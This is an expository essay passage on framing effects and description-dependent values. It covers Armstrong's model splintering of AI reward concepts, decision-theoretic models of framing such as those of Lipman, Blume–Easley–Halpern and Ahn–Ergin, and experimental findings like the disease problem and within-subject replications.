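Many words for things people value refer to several features that usually occur together. When only some of these features are present, it may no longer be clear how the word applies. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering, and his main example in *Reward splintering for AI design* is happiness. Happy people usually feel joy, smile, say in surveys that they are happy, and have a continuous sense of who they are. Someone with frozen face muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. It is harder to say whether someone who cannot form new memories is truly happy, or whether a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever is. Armstrong is inclined to call the person happy but not the program, though he treats both as judgement calls.

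As long as "happy" only describes people, its exact definition doesn't matter much. It matters more to someone who is trying to increase happiness. If she decides that people who cannot form memories are not truly happy, she will be willing to sacrifice their joy for her other goals.

Suppose one of these people spends an evening with friends. A reasoner can describe it as several hours of joy or as an experience the person will never remember, and both descriptions are correct. The reasoner may never have had to ask whether she valued the joy or the memory of it, since in every earlier case people remembered the evenings they enjoyed.

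The number of undecided cases grows with the number of features. If happiness had three features, each present or absent, there would be eight combinations. If she has met only people with all three features or none, her experience settles two combinations and leaves six open. She can classify each of the six as happy or not, so there are 2^6 = 64 ways to extend her concept that fit every case she has seen. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations would be open. Many of the extensions would be bizarre, and a preference for simple rules would exclude most of those, but more than one sensible rule may remain.

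Armstrong also proposes a way to measure how much the choice of extension matters. Imagine an AI that learns to make people happy from data in which a click on "I'm happy with that interaction" earns a reward of 1. In the data, people who click also smile, so a reward for smiles would fit almost as well. The two rewards differ when a smiling person leaves before answering, or when a bored person clicks at random. Suppose the AI gives each candidate reward a weight of one half and can choose among three policies.

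| Policy | Score if smiles count | Score if clicks count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If the AI knew which candidate was right, it could score 10 either way. If it has to choose one policy for the half-and-half mixture, its best choice is C, which scores 6, while A and B each average 5. Armstrong's measure is the difference, 10 − 6 = 4. It would be 0 if smiles and clicks always gave the same scores. An AI that can do more things has more policies to choose from, and some of them may separate features that used to go together.

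Political loyalties can splinter too. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* ask the audience to consider a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, under the heading "Strong underdefined preferences". While Yugoslavia existed, such a person could care deeply about his country without deciding whether he meant Croatia, the federation or its socialist system. When the federation broke up in the 1990s, he could correctly describe Croatia's independence as the birth of his nation's state or as the end of his country. (Armstrong applies the idea to changes of world model as well, such as the move from Newton's physics to relativity.)

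The nationalist's preferences may be incomplete rather than inconsistent. But *Reward splintering for AI design* says that a preference may extend in several ways depending on how someone presents the problem. If so, he could welcome independence under one description and regret it under the other.

Some indecision is just a lack of information. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI runs a company whose teddies grow from human brain tissue but are not human. The tissue makes Armstrong uncomfortable, but he points out that people already have relationships with pets, which are less sentient than humans. He could approve or disapprove of the AI's actions, depending on circumstances. But he would first want to know whether the teddies can suffer, and the answer might settle the matter for him.

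An AI can learn more without its concepts splintering further. If the AI that collects clicks discovers that people in a good mood click "happy" more often, it can predict clicks better and has no reason to change what it counts as a reward. New concepts can even resolve a conflict. Armstrong imagines an AI that has learned to make people happy and to enforce the law, but has never had to choose between them. It might infer that its programmers approve of both, and then use their approval as its guide when the two conflict.

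### What would count against the claim?

Complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for representational inconsistency. Schelling's tax schedule and Arrow's survival figures are simple situations that produce large inconsistencies. A warehouse with a million items at fixed prices produces none, because its total value is the sum of the prices however the staff group the boxes. These examples are compatible with the more modest claim that adding elements makes conflict more likely for someone who has no single rule that guarantees consistency.

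An experiment could test that claim by asking the same people to value plans with three, five and ten effects, grouping each plan's effects in several ways. If the gaps between the values a person gave the same plan did not widen as the plans grew, the claim would be wrong, at least for those people and plans. The experimenters would need to use the same number of groupings for every plan, since the largest gap among fifty values will usually exceed the largest gap among five even if complexity makes no difference. They would also need to repeat each question, because people may answer more randomly when a plan is complicated.

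As a plan grows, the gaps may shrink as a percentage of its value but still grow in pounds. Suppose that each effect is worth about £5 million, and that a description misjudges each one by £1 million, upwards or downwards at random. With four effects, the errors typically add up to about £2 million on a total of £20 million, or 10%. With a hundred, they typically add up to about £10 million on a total of £500 million, or 2%, because most of them cancel out. But if the councillor is comparing two large plans that differ by £5 million, an error of £10 million can reverse her vote. The errors also won't cancel if a description pushes them all in the same direction, as happens when it splits a gain into equal parts and the square root is applied to each.

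The number of kinds of value in a plan may be a better measure of its complexity than the number of parts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function, which scores everything on one scale, suits only narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A warehouse manager who is willing to price every box can have a million boxes without any conflict between values, but a councillor weighing homes against an old neighbourhood may have no agreed rate of exchange between them, even though her plan has only two effects. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, an experiment should vary the number of kinds of value in a plan as well as the number of parts.

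## How does decision theory model someone who values descriptions?

Most models of decisions under uncertainty build on a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A state is one complete way the world might be, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts obey certain axioms ranks them as if she had a probability p(s) for each state and a utility u(o) for each outcome. With finitely many states, the value of an act f is its expected utility:

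EU(f) = the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that the river will flood and do £1,000 of damage to her house. She can insure against all of it for £100.

| Act | River floods | River doesn't flood |
|---|---|---|
| insure | −£100 | −£100 |
| don't insure | −£1,000 | £0 |

If her utility is the amount of money, insuring is worth −100 and not insuring is worth 0.2 × (−1,000) = −200, so she insures.

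A salesman can describe the policy as a way to limit her losses to £100, or as £100 that will probably buy her nothing. Both descriptions are correct, and both turn into the row (−£100, −£100) before anyone assigns a value. The framework has nowhere to record which one she heard. It cannot record the wording of an event either, because an event is just a set of states and has one probability. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, point out that Savage's model therefore assumes extensionality implicitly. (The possible-worlds objection to representational inconsistency relies on the same assumption.)

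Somebody has to translate the salesman's words into states, outcomes and acts. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) note that the analyst usually does this without discussion, and ask what guarantees that the decision maker acts as if she used the same translation. Economists and philosophers have since proposed several ways to relax the assumption that she does.

### Adding impossible states

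Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines an agent who can take either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. The definition of √2 settles the digit, so the box contains $200 in every logically consistent state, and Savage's framework treats it the same as a certain $200. But most people would be unsure what was in the box, and some would take the $100.

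One could add states in which √2 has different digits. Lipman gives three reasons not to add every such state to Savage's framework. First, if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the model needs at least 100,000 states, and she has to rank every act defined on them even though she cannot work out a digit. Second, it is unclear which impossible states to include. A person who fails to see that 200 × 1 = 200 would need a state in which it is false. Third, Savage's axioms require sensible preferences after the agent learns any event, even an impossible one, such as that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. Savage suspected in 1967 that any attempt to drop logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

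Lipman instead starts with the consistent states and infers the impossible ones from the agent's choices. The agent still chooses between ordinary acts, but her information consists of sentences rather than sets of states, and she has a separate preference ranking for each set of sentences she might learn. Two sets of sentences are logically equivalent if they are true in the same consistent states. Lipman shows that in the standard model, logically equivalent sets must lead to the same ranking.

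For a small example, take the numbers that Kahneman used. A card shows either 3,288 or 3,289, and a ticket pays £100 if it shows 3,288. Someone may tell the agent A, "the card shows 137 × 24", or B, "the card shows 3,288". The sentences are equivalent, but she can't multiply in her head, so she would pay up to £100 for the ticket after hearing B and only £60 after hearing A. No probabilities on the two consistent states can produce both prices. Adding an impossible state solves the problem:

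| State | A | B | Ticket pays | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card shows 3,288 | true | true | £100 | 0.3 |
| card shows 3,289 | false | false | £0 | 0.5 |
| card shows 3,289, which equals 137 × 24 | true | false | £0 | 0.2 |

B leaves only the top state, so the ticket is worth £100. A leaves the top and bottom states, and the top one's probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, so the ticket is worth £60. She maximises expected utility correctly, but over a set of states that includes a mistake in arithmetic.

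Lipman's main theorem gives the conditions under which this construction is possible. A utility function must represent each of the agent's rankings, and her judgements about which information is more informative must be consistent with one another. For instance, if she judges I at least as informative as I′, and I′ at least as informative as I″, then she must judge I at least as informative as I″. With one further mild condition, these requirements are sufficient. They exclude some realistic people. For example, Lipman's model cannot represent an agent who, with ten minutes to think, can work out I′ from I, or I″ from I′, but not I″ from I.

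The model also limits where wording can matter. The agent may react differently to two sentences about the card. But the ticket is a function from consistent states to payments, so it is the same act however the seller describes it.

### Choosing between programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern let the wording of the options matter too. Their agent does not begin with states or outcomes. She begins with tests, which are statements such as "the economy will be strong next year", and with primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". She can combine tests using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then

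if t then a else b

is also a choice, and it can appear inside a longer one. Her preferences rank these little programs as strings of symbols, and may be incomplete.

Two translations connect the programs to Savage's framework. A test interpretation assigns to each test the set of states in which it is true. A choice interpretation assigns an act to each choice, and "if t then a else b" gives the outcome of a in the states where t is true and the outcome of b in the others. The agent also has what Blume and colleagues call a theory, a set of tests she takes to be true in every state. The n primitive tests can be true or false in 2^n combinations, called atoms, and her theory rules some of them out.

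The main axiom is cancellation. In its simplest form, it concerns two lists that contain the same choices in a different order. Items in the same position form a pair. If, in every pair before the last, the agent ranks the item from the first list at least as high as the item from the second, then in the last pair she must rank the item from the second list at least as high as the item from the first. For the lists a, b, c and b, c, a, this is transitivity. If she ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, she must rank a at least as high as c.

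The form that Blume and colleagues need compares the lists atom by atom. Suppose one list contains "£10 for certain" and "nothing", and the other contains "£10 if it rains" and "£10 if it stays dry". The lists have no item in common, but each yields £10 once and nothing once, whatever the weather. So if the agent ranks £10 for certain at least as high as £10 if it rains, she must rank £10 if it stays dry at least as high as nothing.

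Their theorem shows that the agent's preferences satisfy cancellation (in a slightly stronger form if the preferences are incomplete) if and only if there are states, outcomes, interpretations, and a set of probability and utility functions that represent those preferences. She ranks a at least as high as b when a has at least as much expected utility under every probability and utility function in the set. If her preferences are complete, one probability function and one utility function are enough, and the atoms that her theory allows can serve as the states.

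States and outcomes are therefore part of the result, like probabilities and utilities, and the result isn't unique. Suppose an agent ranks four programs in this order, from best to worst: a; if t then a else b; if t then b else a; b. Her ranking fits any probability of t above one half and any utility function that assigns a higher utility to a than to b.

One of their examples is a choice between two cancer treatments, like the one that Arrow described. Test t1 gives the survival figures. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while the figures for radiation are 100 and 22. Test t2 gives the corresponding deaths, which are 10 and 66 for surgery and 0 and 78 for radiation. (Both tests also include figures for the first year.) A patient who reads the survival figures compares these programs:

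- if t1 then surgery else a
- if t1 then radiation else a

Both give a when t1 is false, so her ranking depends only on what she would choose if t1 were true. A patient who reads the deaths makes the same comparison with t2 in place of t1. To the analyst, t1 and t2 are obviously equivalent. But "90 live" and "10 die" are separate primitive tests, and nothing in the axioms forces the patient to link them. If she doesn't, there are four atoms to consider. Suppose that each has probability ¼, with these invented utilities:

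| Atom | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| t1 and t2 both true | 6 | 5 |
| only t1 true | 8 | 3 |
| only t2 true | 2 | 7 |
| neither true | 5 | 5 |

Given t1, surgery is worth (6 + 8)/2 = 7 and radiation (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Given t2, surgery is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and radiation (5 + 7)/2 = 6. She chooses surgery when she reads about survivors and radiation when she reads about deaths, and she maximises expected utility both times. Blume and colleagues measure such a bias by the probability that one test is true and the other false, which is ½ here.

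Now suppose she realises that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, and likewise for the other figures. Adding these equivalences to her theory rules out the two middle rows. Given either test, only the top row is left, and she chooses surgery by 6 to 5.

Cancellation guarantees this agreement in general. Suppose that programs a and b lead to the same primitive choice on every atom her theory allows. If one list contains only a and the other only b, there are no earlier pairs to check, so the axiom requires her to rank b at least as high as a. Swapping the lists gives the reverse, so she is indifferent. The axiom therefore implies description invariance for every equivalence between tests that she accepts.

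An experimenter can, in principle, check which equivalences those are by offering the patient a bet that pays £100 if exactly one of t1 and t2 is true. A patient who sees the equivalence should pay nothing for this bet. If money is worth the same to her in every state, paying nothing means she gives the two middle rows zero probability, so she has to choose the same treatment under both descriptions. Someone who refused to pay even a penny for the bet but still switched treatments would violate the model, and her switch would be hard to explain by ignorance of the equivalence.

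Without such checks, the model can accommodate too much. Blume and colleagues cite a result by Grabiszewski that for almost any orderly ranking of a finite set of acts, there is some set of states on which the ranking maximises expected utility. They conclude that an ordinary framing experiment tests two hypotheses together: that people maximise expected utility, and that they understand the problem as the experimenter does. If the results differ from the prediction, either hypothesis could be false.

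### Weights for the events on a list

Ahn and Ergin consider contracts that people read as lists. One health plan has a $500 deductible for surgery. Another has a $500 deductible for laminotomy (an operation on the spine) and a $500 deductible for all other surgery. The two plans provide identical cover, but a customer who had not thought of laminotomies might pay more for the second.

In their model, a list divides the states into events that don't overlap, and each event E has a weight N(E). If the list contains the events E1 to En, the agent judges the probability of Ei to be

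N(Ei) / (N(E1) + … + N(En)).

She then calculates expected utility as usual. If the weight of a combined event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the list makes no difference and the model reduces to Savage's. Otherwise, her probabilities depend on how the list divides the events.

Suppose a life insurance policy pays £100 on death, every death is due to illness or accident, and the agent's utility is the amount of money. She gives a weight of 2 to illness, 2 to accident, 3 to "illness or accident" and 7 to survival.

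| Events on the list | Weights | Probability of death | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| death, survival | 3, 7 | 3/10 | £30 |
| death by illness, death by accident, survival | 2, 2, 7 | 4/11 | about £36.40 |

Here the description changes the likelihood weights but leaves the utility of the outcomes unchanged. She values £100 the same throughout, but thinks she is more likely to collect it when the list names two ways to die. Splitting survival has the opposite effect. If death is listed as one event, and she gives "survival in good health" a weight of 5 and "survival in poor health" a weight of 4, the probability of death falls to 3/12 and the policy is worth £25.

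The eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert made a mistake of this kind about two tosses of a coin. He listed three outcomes (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads), considered them equally likely, and concluded that the chance of at least one head was 2/3. If he had split the first outcome into heads-heads and heads-tails, equal weights would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

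Ahn and Ergin assume that when the agent compares two contracts, she reads both and so uses every distinction that either one makes. If an insurer shows her both wordings of the life policy together, she values each at £36.40 and is indifferent between them. She gives the policy two different values only when she sees the wordings on separate occasions.

This assumption also allows her preferences to form a cycle. Suppose another, slightly worse policy pays £100 for death by illness and £99 for death by accident, so anyone describing it has to mention the two causes separately.

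- She prefers £33 in cash to the original policy, which is worth £30 when death is one event.
- She prefers the original policy to the worse one, because the comparison splits death in two and the values are £36.40 and £36.20.
- She prefers the worse policy, at £36.20, to £33 in cash.

Ahn and Ergin prove that these circles are unavoidable in their model. If an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for each list and contain no circles at all, her probabilities cannot depend on the list. Their main theorem therefore excludes only some circles, those among simple bets in which each event is incompatible with the next. Together with the standard axioms and Savage's sure-thing principle, that is exactly what the weights require. (The sure-thing principle holds that if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, those shared outcomes do not affect which act is better.)

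The weights could depend on the list partly because people overlook unmentioned possibilities, as the laminotomy example suggests. Ahn and Ergin also cite an experiment in which people's judgements about whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the week changed when the other six days were listed separately. People already know the days of the week, so some of the effect must come from how much attention each item gets.

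### Values without complete worlds

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* drops a different part of Savage's framework, the assumption that values start from fully specified outcomes. It follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave probabilities and values directly to events. If A and B cannot both happen, their values have to satisfy

V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

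The councillor's two summaries of plan Z fit this formula. Many homes are worth 4 to her with heavy demolition and 10 with light demolition, so if the two are equally likely, the event "many homes" is worth 7. This is consistent with her value of 0 for "heavy demolition", because that is a different event and each event covers many plans.

She can divide "many homes" further, by rent or by street, and the formula determines how the new values must relate to the old one. She never has to reach a complete world, which in this framework would be an event so specific that it settled every question. The axioms don't require any such event to exist.

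Demski argues that this makes some values easier to compute. Imagine that the future is worth 1 if somebody ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. An agent who watches the button for a million days without seeing a press still cannot tell whether the future is worth 1 or 0. But she can calculate an expected value if she gives a probability of ½ to nobody ever pressing it, ¼ to a first press on day 1, ⅛ to a first press on day 2, and so on. The event "nobody presses it on day 1" has a probability of ¾, and the probability of a first press after day 1 is ¼, so the event's value is ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓. After two days without a press the value is 1/5, and after three it is 1/9. She can calculate each of these values, and they are all she needs to make decisions.

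The reviewer who found the case weak was not convinced that this works in general. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite record of presses. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can calculate. The reviewer also complained that Demski had not explained in what language the agent forms its propositions, or how it revises their values after an observation. A utility function could instead be defined over the world as the agent ordinarily describes it, in terms of people and houses, and the agent would use physics only to predict what would happen to them.

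Another commenter thought Demski had created the problem with the button himself. If all that matters is whether anyone ever presses it, the commenter argued, two outcomes are enough and the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent only ever observes single days, so two outcomes are too few to represent what it sees. He conceded that the essay had only shown a plausible alternative to one view of utility functions, and had not made much of a case against utility functions in general.

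In his reply to the reviewer, Demski raised a problem closer to the councillor's. He asked how someone could reconcile the values of two world models, such as that of classical economics and that of a hippie, which mostly refer to different things. He thought this took philosophical work that might never be finished, and saw that as a reason not to assume a fixed set of worlds with a value for each. The reviewer replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI should just learn how they change. On that view, no principle of rationality has to explain how to reconcile the two models.

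An agent can value events directly and still be consistent. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, two logically equivalent propositions are the same event, so they have one value. Demski hopes to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Such an agent could give two equivalent sentences different values for a while, and would bring the values together as it found the proof of equivalence.

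### Does the inconsistency survive logical omniscience?

The models give different answers to this question.

| Model | What the agent ranks | What a description can change | If she sees every logical equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipman | acts, given what she has heard | which states she considers possible | the inconsistency vanishes |
| Blume and colleagues | programs | which tests and choices she treats as the same | it vanishes for tests but can remain for choices |
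| Ahn and Ergin | lists of events and payments | the weights of events | it can remain under uncertainty |
| Demski, after Jeffrey and Bolker | events | nothing | there is none |

If an agent reacts the same way to equivalent sentences, Lipman's model of her needs no state in which one is true and the other false. It may still need incomplete states, which leave some sentences undecided, if she violates the sure-thing principle. Lipman mentions in a footnote that some people also speak of framing effects when an agent knows that two forms of information are equivalent but reacts to them differently. He does not object to this usage, but he does not study such agents. Adding impossible states might still let his theorem fit their choices, but the model would then represent them as unsure of an equivalence they had proved.

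Blume and colleagues call an agent logically omniscient if she recognises every tautology built from "and" and "not". Most of their paper assumes that she does, though a later section allows her to miss that two long formulas are equivalent. Their patient can be omniscient in this sense and still switch treatments, because the equivalence between 90 survivors and 10 deaths depends on the meaning of the words and a subtraction, so it is not a tautology. If logical omniscience is defined more broadly, to cover everything that follows from what she knows, the equivalence becomes part of her theory and she stops switching.

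A theory contains only tests, so it cannot express that two choices are equivalent. Blume and colleagues note this limit in discussing retirement savings. An employee who splits her money equally between a stock fund and a bond fund holds the same mixture as one who puts everything into a balanced fund, but no set of tests can express that the two programs are equivalent. The same limit applies to the councillor's choices. Suppose her primitive choices are "build the homes for 500 families", "repair the existing houses" and "end the old neighbourhood". Her ranking of the three is complete and transitive, so it satisfies cancellation, and the theorem represents it with a single state and three outcomes worth 10, 6 and 4.

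The model therefore fits the councillor's votes, even though she is logically omniscient and knows that the first and third choices are both plan W. But it does so by treating W as two plans with two outcomes, which Broome's principle was meant to block. Blume and colleagues assume that someone who regards two programs as equivalent will be indifferent between them, but she is not indifferent between the first and third choices.

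In Ahn and Ergin's model, a woman can know that every death is due to illness or accident and still give the parts a total weight of 4 and the whole a weight of 3. Nothing in the formula connects her weights to what she can prove. If the weights reflect possibilities she has overlooked, a full list will correct them, but if they reflect attention, they may persist. The weights affect her valuations only when she is uncertain what she will receive. Her probabilities always add up to 1, so a policy that pays £100 in every event on the list is worth £100 however the list divides the events. The councillor knows what will happen if the council builds W, so regrouping events cannot change her valuation from 10 to 4.

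None of the models represents someone who, like her, knows that r1 and r2 describe the same plan but values it differently under each description. Blume and colleagues' model, in which people rank programs, comes closest. To represent her, Blume and colleagues would have to let a theory state that two choices are the same plan, and drop the assumption that anyone who accepts that statement must be indifferent between them.

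## What have experiments found?

The councillor knows that r1 and r2 describe the same plan, yet she values it at 10 under one and at 4 under the other. To reproduce her case, an experimenter would make sure that one person knew all the facts and saw that the two descriptions were equivalent, then ask that person to value the situation under each. Most framing experiments use a simpler design, giving each description to a different group and comparing the groups' answers.

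### The disease problem

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Each student chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a risky one.

| Group | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
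|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| 155 students | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

On the obvious reading, both groups had the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a change of reference point. In their account, the first wording makes it natural for students to compare each programme with 600 deaths, so they see survivors as gains. The second makes it natural to compare each programme with no deaths, so they see victims as losses. Each additional life saved or lost makes less difference to them than the one before.

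The square root, which the £100 example used for gains, shows how this reverses the choice. Saving 200 people is worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3, or about 8.2, so the sure programme has the higher value. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400, or −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −2√600 / 3, or about −16.3, so the risky programme has the higher value.

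No student saw both wordings, but the result is still relevant because representational inconsistency concerns the value a person would assign if a given description were in mind. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of such students would choose the sure programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second, since no smaller share could produce a gap of 50 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show why they would. A student who read that 400 people will die may not have thought about the 200 survivors, and nobody asked the students whether the two wordings meant the same thing.

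Many researchers have since repeated the experiment and usually found smaller gaps. Kühberger and colleagues (1999) combined more than 40 studies of similar problems and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers from over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect about as large as a change from 35% to 65%. DeKay and colleagues (2022) replaced the people in the story with money, animals or crops and varied the numbers and probabilities, and the gap still averaged about 26 percentage points.

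### Does "200 people will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel argues that readers may not understand the two sure programmes as the same situation. Someone with £25 can truthfully say "I have £20", and "200 people will be saved" can likewise mean that at least 200 will be. The first sure programme could then save more than 200 people. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the second could save fewer. A student who read them this way and liked only the first would be consistent.

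Mandel tested how people interpret the numbers, using a story about 600 people in a war-torn region. When the description gave only one of the two numbers, 64% of participants said they had read it as "at least" that many and 30% as exactly that many. In another experiment, he added the word "exactly" to the disease problem. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when its outcome was described as lives saved and 26% when it was described as lives lost. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

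Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition, and the fall was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already used the word when he gave the problem to 250 of his students, of whom 63% chose to save 200 people for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die for sure. Some people probably do read the numbers as minimums, but that can't explain an effect that persists when the text rules out that reading.

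A related objection is that the original descriptions are incomplete in different ways. The text gives only the good result of the sure programme ("200 people will be saved") or only the bad one ("400 people will die"), but it gives both results of the risky programme. Earlier work suggested that framing effects arise only from this mismatch. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this on samples of 906 and 521 people. They described the options by their good results, bad results or both, which gave nine combinations in each frame and 81 (9 × 9) pairs to compare.

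The mismatch accounted for part of the effect, but to the researchers' surprise, some of it remained when both options had complete descriptions, such as one saying both that 200 people will be saved and that 400 will not be. Only 97 people had chosen between complete descriptions. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who resembled the American population, including 477 who saw complete descriptions, and found the effect again.

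The complete descriptions resemble r1 and r2, which arrange the same facts about plan W differently. Nobody in that condition had to work out how many people would die, so a missing number is a poor explanation of the remaining effect. Participants may still have inferred something from the wording. DeKay's result also concerns averages over people, so it doesn't show how any individual would answer on seeing both versions.

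### Splitting and grouping outcomes

The disease problem redescribes lives saved as lives lost. An experimenter can also keep describing outcomes as gains but change how the situation is divided into parts, as the councillor does when she regroups the effects of a plan. Tversky and Kahneman designed such a test in 1986, using lotteries in which a player draws a coloured marble. In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) gave both versions to 89 students at Wichita State University, who chose between A and B in one version and between C and D in the other.

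| Lottery | Chances of winning | Chances of losing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% of $45, 1% of $30 | 1% of $15, 2% of $15 |
| B | 6% of $45, 1% of $45 | 1% of $10, 2% of $15 |
| C | 6% of $45, 1% of $30 | 3% of $15 |
| D | 7% of $45 | 1% of $10, 2% of $15 |

In every lottery, the other 90% of marbles pay nothing. Merging two equal losses in A gives C, and merging two equal wins in B gives D. B is at least as good as A for every colour of marble, and 96% of the students chose it. Yet only 33% chose D over C. At least 56 of the 89 students therefore preferred B to A and C to D, so they ranked the same two lotteries in opposite ways.

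Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this reversal because C seems to offer two ways to win and one way to lose, while D seems to offer one way to win and two ways to lose. Limited reasoning can explain the reversal, because nearly all the students chose the better lottery when the layout made it obvious, so a student who noticed that D was the same lottery as B could have corrected her second choice. Missing information can't explain it, since the students could read every chance and payment.

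Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they divided one gamble into two stages. 85 people had a 75% chance of going home with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game started, they had to choose what they would take in that stage, and 74% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Both groups had the same overall chances of winning the same prizes, because 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% of the second group chose the 25% chance of $30. One participant in ten played for real money. People may not have thought to multiply the probabilities, even though the calculation is easy.

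Grouping also affects judgements of probability. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram listed causes such as the battery and the fuel system, then "all other problems", which people gave about 8%. When the experimenters removed several of the named causes, the share for "all other problems" rose to only about 14%. It should have risen to about 47%, the total that people who saw the full diagram had given to the removed causes and "all other problems". A cause also received a larger share when the experimenters divided it into two branches.

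Tversky and Koehler built a general account of such results in 1994, which they called support theory. In it, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of one event can have different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support s(A), which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

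P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

In the theory, if A1 and A2 are separate parts that together make up A, then s(A) is at most s(A1) + s(A2). Unpacking an event into its parts can therefore raise the total but not lower it. In one test, Stanford students put the chance that a random American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

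These studies resemble the councillor's case less than the disease problem does. Someone who knew how often cars fail, or Americans die, from each cause could answer from that knowledge and would have no reason to let the list affect the answer. The car study depends on people overlooking causes that are missing from the list.

Hsee's 1998 dinnerware study examined a different kind of context, the other options people see. He asked people how much they would pay for a set of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, of which 7 were intact and 9 broken. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

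The separate valuations look like a mistake, because the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and seven more usable pieces, but they could reflect missing information. Someone who sees only the larger set can easily tell that nine pieces are broken, but she may not know how many pieces to expect for the money. Seeing the other set gives her something to compare it with. If so, the gap between $23 and $32 doesn't show two values for one fully known situation.

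### How many people contradict themselves?

A difference between groups that each saw one version of a question doesn't show how many individuals would contradict themselves if they answered both. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point about moral judgements in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, so they tested four kinds of moral framing effect by showing each person both versions.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, did the same with 292 Princeton students and two problems. The students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. They also voted twice between two candidates. Each candidate's economic policies stayed the same, but the experimenters changed which candidate represented the status quo. The programmes and candidates had different names the second time, so that students would not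 recognise the repetition from the names.

| Problem | Same choice both times | Switched as predicted | Switched the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| disease | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| candidates | 62% | 22% | 16% |

The last column gives a rough measure of noise. If wording had no effect and people sometimes answered at random, about as many would switch in one direction as in the other. In the disease problem, three times as many switched in the predicted direction as in the opposite one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For the candidates, the two kinds of switch were almost equally common. LeBoeuf and Shafir also accept that changing the status quo alters more than the description. Subtracting one column from the other gives a net shift of 14 percentage points in the disease problem, less than half of the 32-point gap between the groups' first answers. This suggests that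 many students made their second answer agree with their first.

Lambdin and Shaffer's 89 students also answered both versions of the disease problem. When the text mentioned survivors, 62% chose the sure programme, compared with 34% when it mentioned deaths, so at least 28% of the students switched. Half the students saw both versions on one page and half on two pages, but the layout made no significant difference. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

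One framing effect did not appear in the same study. The students imagined deciding a custody case between an average parent and one with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. An earlier experiment had suggested that people would choose the second parent both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it. Here 74% awarded custody to the average parent and 24% denied it to that parent, so about three quarters favored the average parent under either question.

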